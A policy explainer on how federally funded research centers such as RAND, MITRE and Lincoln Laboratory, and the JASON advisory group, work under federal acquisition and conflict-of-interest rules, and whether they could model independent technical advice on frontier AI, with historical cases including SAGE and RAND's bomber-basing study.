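# Federally funded research centers and JASON as models for independent technical advice on AI

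## What federally funded research centers and JASON are

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and the JASON group of scientists have long given the US government technical advice, and neither exists to sell products. Some people now propose a similar institution for artificial intelligence because many experts on frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) work for the companies that build them or hold shares in those companies. Their advice may be honest and correct, but they have a stake in whether a model is judged safe to release, and an official without technical staff has few ways to check what they say.

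The government has some technical staff for AI at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Unlike CAISI, an FFRDC or a panel like JASON would be outside the civil service, but close enough to an agency to work with its secrets.

The problem also exists outside AI. The Defense Department has many scientific advisers besides JASON, but as the science writer Finkbeiner noted in *JASON past, present, and future* (2011), it chooses them itself and they often come from the defense industry.

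### What makes a center an FFRDC

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that gets most of its money from a federal agency. A contractor runs it under a long-term agreement, and it may not compete with private firms for most federal work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, reserves FFRDCs for long-term research needs that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. According to Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), an overview for the Congressional Research Service, an FFRDC can see government and supplier data that a normal contractor would not, including sensitive and proprietary data. In exchange, it accepts rules against conflicts of interest.

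Federally funded research centers grew out of the Second World War, when the government needed scientists quickly and thought its own hiring rules were too rigid to recruit them. Because contractors run the centers, many federal limits on pay and hiring still do not apply to their staff. Contracts run for up to five years, but agencies often renew them. One Energy Department center, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has operated under the same contract since 1964. These long relationships are meant to help a center keep good people and learn what its agency needs.

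Federally funded research centers got their current name in 1967, when a memorandum replaced the term "Federal Contract Research Centers". The memorandum also set out criteria, including that a center should get at least 70 percent of its funding from the federal government, usually from one agency, and should be either a separate corporation or a distinct unit within a larger one. The National Science Foundation keeps the official list but does not decide which centers belong on it. It adds a center after the head of an agency approves one and notifies the foundation in writing.

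That agency is the center's sponsor. Under the regulation, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2025), the sponsor "manages, administers, monitors, funds, and is responsible for" the center's overall use. Several agencies can share a center if one of them agrees to act as primary sponsor. Other organizations may pay for particular work without signing the sponsoring agreement, which sets the center's purpose and limits. For JASON, "sponsor" has the looser meaning of the agency that commissions and pays for a study.

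The organization that operates an FFRDC is its parent. RAND and MITRE are each the parent of several FFRDCs, although people often refer to them as FFRDCs themselves. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) names RAND as the administrator of the Arroyo Center, Project Air Force and other centers, but has no entry for RAND as a whole. A center can also change parents. The Science and Technology Policy Institute remained an FFRDC when the Institute for Defense Analyses, another nonprofit, took it over from RAND in December 2003. The distinction between center and parent matters in practice because the ban on competing with private firms applies only to the center.

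### Three types of center

The Defense Department sorts FFRDCs into three types, which the National Science Foundation has also adopted. Research and development laboratories invent and prototype new technology. Study and analysis centers advise on policy, strategy and the choice between alternatives. Systems engineering and integration centers help an agency specify, choose and test complicated systems that other companies build. Gallo counts 26 laboratories, 10 study and analysis centers and 5 systems engineering centers.

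MIT Lincoln Laboratory belongs to the first type, and all four of RAND's centers belong to the second. MITRE's six centers cover all three types and include four of the country's five systems engineering centers. The table combines Gallo's classification with spending figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026).

| Center | Parent | Sponsor | Type | R&D spending, fiscal 2025 ($ million) |
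|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | Defense | Research laboratory | 1,504 |
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Defense | Systems engineering | 1,504 |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | MITRE | Treasury and others | Systems engineering | 203 |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | MITRE | Transportation | Research laboratory | 201 |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | MITRE | Health and Human Services | Study and analysis | 188 |
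| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | MITRE | Homeland Security | Systems engineering | 162 |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | MITRE | Commerce | Systems engineering | 30 |
| National Defense Research Institute | RAND | Defense | Study and analysis | 79 |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | RAND | Homeland Security | Study and analysis | 57 |
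| Project Air Force | RAND | Defense | Study and analysis | 55 |
| Arroyo Center | RAND | Defense | Study and analysis | 46 |

The labels are rough. RAND's centers report all their spending as applied research, while MITRE's health center, also labeled "study and analysis," reports about 98 percent of its spending as experimental development. The types are still useful for thinking about AI, because "advice on AI" could mean quite different jobs. A body that wrote papers on what the government should do about frontier models would resemble one of RAND's centers. Testing the models would require more equipment and engineers, so a body that did that would be more like a laboratory or a systems engineering center. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, already sponsors a small systems engineering center for cybersecurity.

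### Where RAND, Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE came from

RAND is the oldest of the three organizations. The Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep the civilian scientists and engineers who had worked on the war. According to RAND's *Our History*, its first assignment was to design a satellite within three weeks. RAND says the project separated from Douglas on May 14, 1948, and became an independent nonprofit. RAND doesn't explain the split in these histories, but it was awkward for an aircraft manufacturer to employ people who advised a service that bought aircraft.

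Lincoln Laboratory followed on July 26, 1951, when the Air Force, Army and Navy signed a charter for Project Lincoln, to be managed by MIT. The project soon took its present name, according to the laboratory's seventy-fifth anniversary account. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and was building bombers that could cross the Arctic, and the laboratory's task was to develop SAGE, the first air defense system to cover the continent. Gallo mistakenly places the laboratory's founding in the Second World War and gives its purpose as radar. The mistake is probably easy to make, because the laboratory traces its roots to MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which did develop radar during the war. MIT says it runs Lincoln Laboratory for no fee and recovers only its costs.

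MITRE was formed in 1958, when about 480 Lincoln Laboratory staff moved to a new nonprofit. Someone had to turn SAGE from a research project into a working system that many companies would build, and according to an encyclopedia entry, *MITRE Corporation*, the Air Force could not find a for-profit company to do it. MITRE's *Our Story* describes the new company as an objective adviser in systems engineering, standing between academic researchers and industry. MITRE began civilian work in 1959 with an air traffic control project for the Federal Aviation Administration, but its aviation center did not become an FFRDC until 1990. Its other civilian centers date from between 1998 and 2014.

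Usually, an agency with an urgent technical job looked for people it could not hire itself and was reluctant to get from a company with something to sell. Independent advice, from people free to tell the agency it was wrong, was only part of the purpose. Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE, for example, began as builders and engineers.

### How large the system is

As of February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 FFRDCs. The Energy Department had 16 and the Defense Department 10. The National Science Foundation had five, mostly observatories and other scientific facilities. The federal government funded more than $31 billion of research and development at the centers in fiscal 2024, about 17 percent of all the research and development it funded that year, up from 5 percent in 1953.

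The centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, of which $31.3 billion was federal money, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics report *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Spending was nearly flat from the year before, and fell by a little over 2 percent after inflation. Some of the earlier growth came from a change in reporting, because in fiscal 2024 Idaho National Laboratory began to count nearly all of its work as research and development, which helped add $964 million to its reported total. About 96,000 people worked on research and development at the centers in 2025, about 46,000 of them researchers.

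The $31 billion covers much more than independent advice. About a third goes to three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons (Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore). The ten study and analysis centers together spent roughly $840 million in fiscal 2025, under 3 percent of the total. More than a fifth of that $840 million went through MITRE's health center, and RAND's four centers together spent about $236 million. A new AI center that mainly did studies would belong with the study and analysis centers. One that ran large experiments on models might cost a good deal more.

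A university affiliated research center (UARC) is similar to an FFRDC. There are 15, all with Defense Department sponsors. A UARC has the same kind of long-term tie to an agency, but it must belong to a university and include education in its mission, and it has more freedom to compete for other contracts. Gallo reports that federal commitments to UARCs in fiscal 2023 ranged from $355,000 for one center to $963 million for another.

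### JASON

JASON is much smaller than the federally funded centers and works differently. In the late 1950s, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, many academic physicists spent their summers consulting on military projects. Defense contractors handed out the work and made twice as much from it as the physicists did, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington*. A few physicists at Berkeley decided to bypass the contractors and set up their own company, Theoretical Physics Incorporated. Charles Townes, a Columbia physicist then working at the Institute for Defense Analyses, heard of the plan and took it to Herbert York, the head of defense research, who approved $250,000. Townes then persuaded the founders to join his institute instead of going into business.

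JASON's founders listed the physicists they most wanted to work with, and about 80 percent of those they invited joined. Palladium dates the founding to December 1959, while Finkbeiner puts it in January 1960, when around 20 physicists came together. The usual date is 1960. The name comes from the Greek myth and is not an acronym.

JASON has chosen its own members ever since. They keep their ordinary jobs and meet for about six weeks each summer. When Finkbeiner described the group in 2011, it met in La Jolla, California, and five to ten agencies sent it questions each year. A question had to be specific and answerable, and the answer had to rest on equations and scientific first principles. JASON did not advise on policy and did not think it could do useful social science. All the members had top-secret clearances. Between half and three-quarters of the studies were classified, which makes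 the group's record hard for outsiders to judge.

In JASON's early years, its members heard classified briefings each spring and then chose what to study themselves. By 2011 they worked on sponsors' questions and operated "on billable hours", as the incoming head Gerald Joyce put it. The first members were nearly all physicists, but JASON added computer scientists, biologists and others as the questions changed, and by 2011 physicists were only half the group. This broadening is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants such a group to work on AI, though it took decades and caused some acrimony at the start.

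JASON's pay is good by academic standards but poor by industry's. Members earned $850 a day in 2004, and Finkbeiner estimated that they could make ten times as much consulting for companies. Their main sacrifice was time, and the group's leaders worried about members who came for four days a week or skipped a summer.

Finkbeiner counted 30 to 40 JASON members in 2011. The public radio station WAMC reported about 60 in 2019, and a Pentagon notice preserved on HigherGov as *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* put the figure at about 70 by May 2026. These counts may not be strictly comparable, since older members can stay on as senior advisers. Most members are academics, but WAMC noted that some worked in private industry.

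JASON is not a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), and it relies on another organization to hold its contract, book its travel, provide classified rooms and computers, and deliver its reports to sponsors. MITRE did this work under a contract due to expire on August 27, 2026. In a May notice, the Pentagon sought an organization to do the work after that date and said it intended to consider only FFRDCs and university-affiliated research centers because it needed the research to be unbiased.

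## The rules meant to keep the advice independent

The Pentagon's expectation that an FFRDC will be unbiased is based mainly on section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. A federal procurement policy office set out the principles in a 1984 letter, and they entered the regulation in 1990, according to Gallo.

### Access in exchange for limits

The section describes a bargain in which a center gets unusual access to data, along with access to government employees and facilities, and often keeps its contract without competing for it again.

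In return, the older official text, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, requires the center to operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence", to be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and to fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. The center also may not use its special access to compete with private firms.

The ban on competing helps keep a center's advice honest, and it also makes the center's access to companies' private data possible. A missile manufacturer may let a center's engineers see its test data if it knows that the center won't bid against it. An AI developer would have a similar worry about showing an unreleased model to an organization that might sell a rival one.

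An organizational conflict of interest exists when an organization's other business could bias its advice, as when a company evaluates its own product, or give it an unfair advantage, as when a company learns its rivals' prices while advising an agency. General federal rules let ordinary contractors work despite such a conflict if an official finds a way to reduce it or a senior official waives the rule. The standard for FFRDCs sounds stricter, because a center must be "free" of these conflicts. But the FFRDC rules contain no test for this, so in practice someone at the sponsor has to judge.

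### What the 2025 rewrite changed

In 2025 the Trump administration began to rewrite the whole regulation under an executive order on federal procurement. The council that maintains the regulation posted a new version of Part 35, which contains the FFRDC rules, on July 24, 2025 (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025). This was "model deviation text", which agencies could adopt in place of the official regulation before the formal process of changing it had finished. Virtually all agencies have adopted such texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Department of Commerce (2025) issued revised language for every part of the regulation and moved the effective dates from December 15, 2025 to January 15, 2026.

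The rewrite of FAR Part 35 kept the bargain in place. Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions, shows that most of the edits shorten sentences and replace "shall" with "must". A few change the meaning slightly, mostly by making the limits on centers firmer. The FFRDC rules now have their own subpart, 35.4.

| Subject | Older text | Text posted in 2025 |
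|---|---|---|
| Using special access to compete with private firms | Not "the Government's intent" | Centers "must not" do it |
| Bidding against other organizations | Banned when an agency requests proposals, except proposals to run an FFRDC | Banned for federal contracts in general, except contracts to run an FFRDC |
| Work that private firms cannot supply | Allowed for customers other than the sponsor | Allowed for agencies other than the sponsor |
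| Examples of possible outside customers | Other agencies, state and local governments, nonprofits and for-profit organizations | The same list without for-profit organizations |

The last two changes matter most for AI. Suppose a developer offered to pay an FFRDC to test its model. Under the older text, the center could point out that the regulation listed for-profit organizations among a center's possible customers. The new text no longer names them. The omission probably doesn't ban such work, since the list only gives examples and each sponsor writes its own limits on outside work. But it gives a center less support for taking money from a company it may later have to assess.

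The new wording is not final either. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three sets of formal proposed rules in June 2026. The second set, which includes Part 35, came out on September 18, with comments due by October 19. The council gave no date for final rules. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the second phase has gone further than the text agencies already use, so the FFRDC rules could change again. For now, agencies follow the 2025 text while the older section remains in the official regulation.

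The general rules on organizational conflicts of interest are less settled. An earlier proposal would have moved them from Part 9 of the regulation, on contractors' qualifications, to Part 3. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* explains that the new Part 3 does not make this change and that the council plans to issue a policy later. Part 35 uses the term "organizational conflict of interest" without defining it, so a change to the general rules could alter what FFRDCs have to avoid even if the FFRDC rules stay the same.

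### The sponsoring agreement and its review

The regulation leaves much of the detail to the sponsoring agreement. Under the current text, published on the government's *FAR Overhaul* site, the agreement or the agency's own policies must state the center's purpose and what happens to its property if the relationship ends. They must also identify any earnings the center has kept and include a plan for using them. Finally, they must include the ban on competing and specify whether the center can work for anyone besides its sponsor and, if so, for whom.

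Before each renewal, at least every five years, the sponsor has to review whether it still needs the center and whether another organization could do the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* notes complaints that agencies do not always weigh those alternatives openly. The review also covers the center's costs and how well it has served the sponsor, including whether it has stayed objective, independent and up to date in its field. The head of the agency makes the final decision on renewal. If the agency wants to stop sponsoring the center, other agencies that use it can take over as sponsor, and if none does, the center has to close.

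The review has an obvious weakness as a check on independence, because the agency that judges whether a center has stayed objective may itself be unhappy with the center's objective findings. A sponsor that dislikes a study can give other reasons for spending less, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether those were the real reasons. In the Defense Department, the primary sponsor must also approve all work before it goes on contract.

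The regulation gives a center some protection by requiring the sponsor to keep its support reasonably steady, though only as far as "agency needs" and the agreement allow. Long agreements also help, because a center with four years left can deliver an unwelcome finding without expecting to immediately lose its sponsor's support.

Before creating a new center, an agency must also verify that no existing source can meet its need effectively, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, inform the White House science office, and make sure that the government has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work. This last condition is awkward for AI, because an agency might want a center precisely because it lacks experts, yet it would need at least a few good ones to judge the center's work. CAISI could perhaps fill that role for a center at the Commerce Department, and the Federation of American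 Scientists suggests that it should.

These steps took the Commerce Department about 17 months when it set up a cybersecurity center. It gave first notice of its plans on April 22, 2013, and awarded MITRE the contract to run the center on September 24, 2014. A frontier model could easily go from new to obsolete in that time.

### The exemption for the parent's other work

The ban on competing covers only the center, so its parent organization, such as MITRE or RAND, and the parent's other subsidiaries can seek contracts that the center could not, as long as the work really is separate.

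Universities run several FFRDCs, and a university could hardly agree to stop competing for federal research money in every department just because it managed one laboratory. Nonprofits may also want income that doesn't depend on one agency, and having that income could make them more willing to disagree with the agency.

The exemption has a drawback, though. A center must at least be a distinct unit of its parent, but it may still share a president, a board and a reputation with the rest of the organization. Its staff could follow every rule and still know that a harsh report would upset one of the parent's other customers.

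The regulation allows industrial firms, not only nonprofits, to run an FFRDC, provided that the center is separate enough. In principle, a company with an interest in AI could therefore apply to run an AI center. The main obstacle would be the rule against organizational conflicts of interest, which a sponsor would have to apply strictly.

### Congress's limits on defense centers

Each year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from using its appropriations to establish a new FFRDC. The ban also covers new centers under an existing parent, so the Pentagon could not ask MITRE or RAND to open an AI center beside the ones they already run. Congress would have to drop the ban, make an exception or let the department give the work to an existing center.

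A permanent law sets a less strict requirement, which would remain if Congress dropped the yearly ban. Before Defense Department money can fund a center that did not exist before June 2, 1986, the head of the agency must send Congress a report on the center's purpose and then wait 60 days.

Congress also caps the staff-years of technical effort the department can buy from its FFRDCs. A staff-year is roughly one researcher or engineer working for a year. The fiscal 2015 appropriations act, for example, set the cap at 5,750 staff-years, of which study and analysis centers could supply no more than 1,125. The act did not count intelligence programs.

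The cap mainly limits how much work goes to FFRDCs instead of private firms, but it probably also affects independence. Because a center cannot grow much, it has less reason to please its sponsor. But the department has to ration staff-years among its centers, which gives officials another way to reward or punish them. A large new AI testing program at a defense center would have to displace other work unless Congress raised the cap.

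None of these limits would stop the Commerce Department from creating an AI center with its own money. The department would still need to meet the regulation's general conditions and persuade Congress to fund the center.

### JASON's different safeguards

The rules in Part 35 do not apply to JASON. Its independence depends more on who its members are and how they earn a living. Members choose new members, so a sponsor cannot fill the group with people who already agree with it, although one has tried. Most members have permanent academic jobs, so if a sponsor stopped asking for advice, they would lose a summer's consulting fees but not their salaries.

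JASON's members are in a quite different position from FFRDC employees, whose jobs may depend on the sponsor's money, and this may explain why JASON can be blunt. But choosing its own members also has drawbacks. Friends and former students may share the same blind spots, and members who know one another well may be slow to ask about each other's business interests.

Sponsors still choose the questions, so a sponsor that would rather not know an answer can avoid asking JASON for it. JASON's members can write what they think, but sponsors own the reports and decide whether to release them, so the members cannot ensure that Congress or the public will read their findings.

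It is much less clear what JASON members must disclose about their own consulting and shareholdings than how the group chooses them. Public descriptions of JASON cover its members' talents at length but include little about disclosure. Members get their daily pay through the organization that manages JASON's contract, which does not make them federal employees, so any duty to disclose would come mainly from that contract or the organization's own policy.

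Members' security clearances reveal only some conflicts of interest. Applicants report past jobs, debts and foreign investments on the standard clearance form so the government can judge whether they could be blackmailed or bribed. They do not have to list ordinary American shares. A physicist with a large holding in an AI company could easily pass the security check and still have a strong financial interest in the findings of a study of that company's model.

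### A hypothetical example: assessing an unreleased model

Suppose the Commerce Department wants to know whether an unreleased AI model could help an attacker break into the software that controls power stations, and the developer agrees to let outside experts test the model for six weeks. The test requires the developer's agreement because the FFRDC rules do not give anyone a right to pre-release access. A center can see what suppliers have given the government, but a developer that has given the government nothing can refuse.

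The department might first turn to its cybersecurity center, which MITRE runs. A center can take only work that fits its purpose. A question about attacks on power stations probably would fit, but a broader one, such as whether the model deceives its users, might not. To use Lincoln Laboratory instead, the department would need permission from the laboratory's sponsor, the Defense Department, and would have to document that the work did not compete with domestic private industry. A private testing company might object that it could do the job itself.

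Suppose an FFRDC's best engineer for a project owns shares in the developer. Part 35 requires the center to be free of conflicts as an organization but does not mention employees' shares, so the center's management would have to decide whether her holding was a problem and whether to take her off the project.

Another part of the regulation does cover individuals, but only for some kinds of work. Subpart 3.11, in the version before the rewrite, requires contractors to collect disclosures from staff who help an agency with its purchasing, for instance by evaluating bids. The disclosures cover investments, consulting, gifts, the financial interests of close family, and talks about a future job. If the department were testing the model because it wanted to buy it, the engineer might well have to tell her employer about the shares. If it only wanted to know whether the model was dangerous, Subpart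 3.11 might not apply, and whether she had to disclose them would depend on her center's contract and internal policy.

Federal law makes it a crime for government employees, including civil servants at CAISI, to take part in a matter that would affect their own financial interests, with exceptions for small holdings and for people who get a waiver. That law does not cover an FFRDC's staff. The Federation of American Scientists points out that top AI researchers may hold equity in private companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. An FFRDC could hire them more easily, partly because the law would not apply to them. The sponsoring agreement could impose a similar rule, but the FFRDC would then lose some of these recruits.

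The engineer would also learn things about the model that the developer's rivals would want to know. Her center could not use that information to compete, and the developer would presumably insist on a confidentiality agreement before giving her access. These rules protect the developer quite well, but they do less to protect the government from an assessment that is too favorable.

Suppose that another division of the center's parent organization sells security advice to the same developer. The ban on competing doesn't forbid this, because the work is outside the FFRDC, but the rule against organizational conflicts of interest might. If the developer is a valuable customer, a reasonable person could doubt that the center would call the developer's model dangerous.

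The parent could respond by separating the two teams, or the sponsor could give the assessment to somebody else. But first the sponsor has to find out about the contract. One passage in the regulation requires a center to disclose its affairs fully, while another requires it to do so "as an FFRDC". A parent could argue from the second passage that it doesn't have to disclose its commercial customers. A careful sponsor would avoid this argument by using the sponsoring agreement to ask for a list of the parent's AI customers.

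Suppose the department asks JASON instead, and the member who knows most about such models spends one day a week consulting for the developer. Nothing in Part 35 requires him to report this or to stay away from the study. His contract with the managing organization might, and his university may have rules on outside work, but those are meant to protect the university, not the agency.

The sensible course would be for him to tell the group and let other members write the report. He might still brief them, as the developer's other staff could, if everyone knew whom he worked for. JASON has several dozen members, so it can usually do without one. But in a field where most leading experts have ties to a few companies, it might have to do without nearly everyone who knew the subject. It would then have to choose between members with a conflict of interest and members who needed to learn the subject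 over the summer.

He could also learn from the study how the government tests models, which would be useful to the developer he works for. Classification or a confidentiality agreement could forbid him to share this, but he would still know it when he went back to that work.

### What the rules leave open

The largest gap in the rules concerns the center's dependence on its sponsor. The regulation deals mainly with outside business interests and treats closeness to the sponsor as a benefit. For many engineering jobs it is, since an agency building an air traffic system, for example, wants advisers who know its needs and answer quickly. But an agency that has publicly praised a new AI program may want to hear that the program works, and a center that owns no shares in any company could still be tempted to give that answer.

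A sponsor's habits can help keep the advice independent. The Federation of American Scientists cites a panel of experts at the Institute for Defense Analyses who said that the best sponsors decide what a laboratory should find out and let it decide how. Part 35 does not require this, and a sponsor that does it still controls which questions the laboratory studies.

Part 35 also does not mention gifts to a center's parent organization, although it requires the sponsoring agreement to account for earnings that the center keeps. RAND has accepted philanthropic money for work on AI. Such a gift can make a parent less dependent on its sponsors, but the donor may have views about AI policy or a stake in an AI company. The general rule against conflicts of interest might cover a gift that could bias a center's advice, but, as with the parent's customers, the sponsor would need to know about the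 gift and care enough to ask.

Part 35 also does not cover later employment. Former federal employees face legal limits on representing a company to the government about matters they handled in office. Those limits do not apply to people who have only worked for an FFRDC or JASON, unless a contract adds similar ones. The temptation to favor a future employer could be unusually strong in AI because companies pay so much more. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that new PhDs who join AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. An FFRDC can pay more than the civil service, but probably not that much more. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to judge its model leniently now, and if she has not yet applied for a job, she has nothing to disclose.

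## Six cases in which the advice can be compared with what followed

Strict rules do not guarantee good advice, and an adviser with obvious conflicts of interest can still be right. Lincoln Laboratory, RAND and JASON have advised on questions whose answers later became clearer. In six cases, the public record is complete enough to compare the advice with what the government did and what happened next.

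### SAGE and the creation of MITRE

After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, MIT physicist George Valley visited an Air Force radar station and found equipment left over from the war and operators with little training. He complained in writing, and by December the Air Force had set up a committee of eight scientists under him to work out how to defend the country against bombers.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of the project describes the committee's reasoning. Radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so a bomber could hide by flying low. Flying low reduced the bomber's range, but the committee worked out that a Soviet bomber would need to do it for only about a tenth of its journey. The existing radars were so far apart that the bomber could reach almost any American city undetected. The solution was to put many radars close together, but their data then had to be combined fast enough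 to guide fighters to the bombers. Valley proposed sending the data over telephone lines to a central computer.

George Valley, the MIT physicist who chaired the Air Force's air defense committee, wanted a computer that could process radar data as it arrived. Computer manufacturers sold nothing that could do this, and they dismissed him as a crackpot. MIT was building such a computer, called Whirlwind, but its sponsor was about to abandon it. In September 1950 the committee had an aircraft fly past a radar outside Boston, and the aircraft's track appeared on Whirlwind's screen.

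MIT's president did not want another large military laboratory and asked for a study of whether the country needed one. The study, Project Charles, brought together 28 scientists, 11 of them from MIT. They endorsed both Valley's plan and the laboratory. Most of them then went to work at the laboratory, perhaps because they believed in the plan, so the study was hardly a check by outsiders.

The Air Force adopted the design, which became the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. The first center, in New Jersey, was ready in July 1958, and the Air Force had installed the system at more than twenty sites by 1961. The government spent $8 billion on SAGE in its first ten years, according to the Dupuy Institute, a military research organization.

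SAGE worked as a piece of engineering. Before it was built, people could reasonably doubt that a computer could direct complicated operations over a wide area in real time. Murphy (1972) argues in *The Early History of the MITRE Corporation*, a draft history that MITRE paid for, that SAGE showed it was possible.

Its military value was much less certain. In December 1953 Bell Telephone Laboratories warned that the system depended on too few centers, which an enemy could bomb or sabotage, and proposed moving some of the work to computers at the radar sites. The Air Force kept the centralized design and later made the centers even more vulnerable. To save money, it put them above ground on land the government already owned, mostly at air defense bases. Some of those bases then became dispersal sites for nuclear bombers, so a Soviet attack on the bombers would also have destroyed much of the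 air defense system.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, critics also complained that SAGE could not stop ballistic missiles. Murphy thinks it is unfair to blame engineers working in 1953 for this, and he is probably right. Still, the United States finished paying for a defense against bombers just as missiles were becoming the greater threat.

Nobody knows how well SAGE would have done against a real attack, but it may have been more useful for warning than for shooting bombers down. *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a 2021 RAND retrospective by Vick and Ashby, explains that planners in the 1950s expected a significant number of Soviet bombers to get through. Early warning and fast communications mattered largely because they would give American bombers time to take off.

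MITRE took over the last stage of the project, which was to connect SAGE to the fighters and missiles it would direct. Lincoln Laboratory would have had to double in size to do this, and MIT refused to let it grow. The Air Force trusted only the engineers who had designed the system, so MIT let them move to the new company. RAND had taken on most of the programming for SAGE's computers but did not want to do such work permanently, so in 1956 it had similarly spun off the programmers as the System Development Corporation.

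The engineers lost some of their independence when they moved to MITRE. At Lincoln Laboratory they had mostly followed their own technical judgment. According to Murphy, the Air Force supervised them more closely at MITRE, pressed them to troubleshoot systems they had not worked on, and let them know that their views were not always welcome. Staff complained of working in a "goldfish bowl."

### RAND's study of bomber bases

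In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose locations for new overseas bomber bases. The Air Force's main bomber, the B-47, could attack targets only about 1,750 nautical miles away without refueling, while the main Soviet targets were at least 3,300 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force planned to keep most of the bombers at home in peacetime and send them overseas when a war began.

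Albert Wohlstetter and three RAND colleagues broadened this to ask which system of bases would let the force do the most damage if the Soviet Union was attacking the bases at the same time. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four systems for the years 1956 to 1961.

| System | How the bombers would operate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | From bases close to the Soviet Union | Second best against a small Soviet attack, but much worse against a larger one |
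| Intermediate overseas bases | From overseas bases farther back | Worst, because it was expensive and still vulnerable |
| US bases with air refueling | From home, meeting tanker aircraft on the way | Safer on the ground, but very expensive |
| US bases with ground refueling | From home, landing briefly overseas for fuel | Best at every level of attack tested |

The team compared the systems mainly by the total cost of destroying a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets. This included the bombers, tankers, bases and defenses, as well as the aircraft that the Air Force would lose in the air and on the ground. The team gave each system defenses and flight routes that suited it, then assumed that the Soviet Union would exploit that system's weaknesses. They also asked how many targets each system could destroy for $40 billion.

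Tankers made air refueling expensive. Each additional tanker extended a bomber's reach by less than the one before, so a B-47 system that could reach 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as one without refueling, and a system that could reach 5,200 cost ten times as much. In one comparison, a campaign to destroy 80 percent of the targets cost 3.2 times as much with air refueling as with ground refueling. By contrast, an overseas refueling base added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a wing of bombers, before counting defenses and expected damage.

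A Soviet attack with 120 atomic bombs on bomber bases in the United States could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers there if they lacked adequate warning, but less than 20 percent if they had it. Bombers stationed overseas would have little chance to escape because most of their bases were near the sea and would get very short warning. A bomber that landed only to refuel would be on the ground near Soviet territory for just two or three hours. With more refueling bases than the bombers needed, any base the Soviets attacked would usually be empty.

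The team did not know how many bombs the Soviet Union would have, so they tested different numbers. Against 30 bombs, the advanced overseas bases did better than air refueling. Against 120, the two cost about the same. The results for ground refueling depended much less on the number of bombs, which was a large part of the case for it. Testing different assumptions is still a good method for advice on a technology whose future is hard to predict.

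The Air Force accepted the warning but not the recommended solution. Vick and Ashby report that the study helped convince Air Force leaders that the existing system urgently needed to change. The leaders chose air refueling, which RAND had judged too expensive, because they believed, correctly, that the government would find the money for nuclear forces. Soviet hydrogen bombs were also making the overseas refueling bases more vulnerable, and General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, wanted to stop depending on foreign bases.

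RAND may have been right about the costs and still have recommended the wrong system. It looked for the best use of a limited budget, but the Air Force could get a larger budget for this force.

The study's military details soon became outdated. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the defenses recommended for the 1950s would be useless against ballistic missiles that arrived with almost no warning. According to the paper, the Soviet Union might have such missiles by the end of the decade. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) found that a surprise attack could still prevent a large response. It proposed some fifty measures that would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense.

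The Soviet threat may have been smaller than it looked. According to Palladium, an American spy flight in July 1956 confirmed that the Soviet Union was nowhere close to matching the US nuclear arsenal. But even a much weaker country could do great damage to bombers parked in the open. The study's most lasting idea was that a nuclear force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive one, and that idea does not depend on the exact size of the Soviet force.

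### The sensor barrier in Vietnam

In the mid-1960s the United States was bombing North Vietnam, partly to cut the supplies going to fighters in the South. JASON studied the effects more than once and concluded that the bombing was futile. Nearly 100,000 North Vietnamese worked full-time on repairs and fixed the damage as fast as the bombers caused it. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, came to agree. He wanted to know whether a barrier could block the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and footpaths that carried the supplies.

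According to Palladium, JASON members spent the summer of 1966 in Santa Barbara, California, reading reconnaissance reports, prisoner interviews and French colonial documents from as far back as the 1890s. They decided that a physical barrier would be pointless. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, listed more than 30 ways to defeat one.

They proposed a barrier of sensors instead. Aircraft would scatter small noisemakers along the trail and drop listening devices into the trees. When someone set off a noisemaker, the listening devices would signal an aircraft overhead, which would pass the signal to a central computer. Operators would decide whether the noise came from enemy forces and, if so, call in an airstrike. The estimated cost was up to $1 billion.

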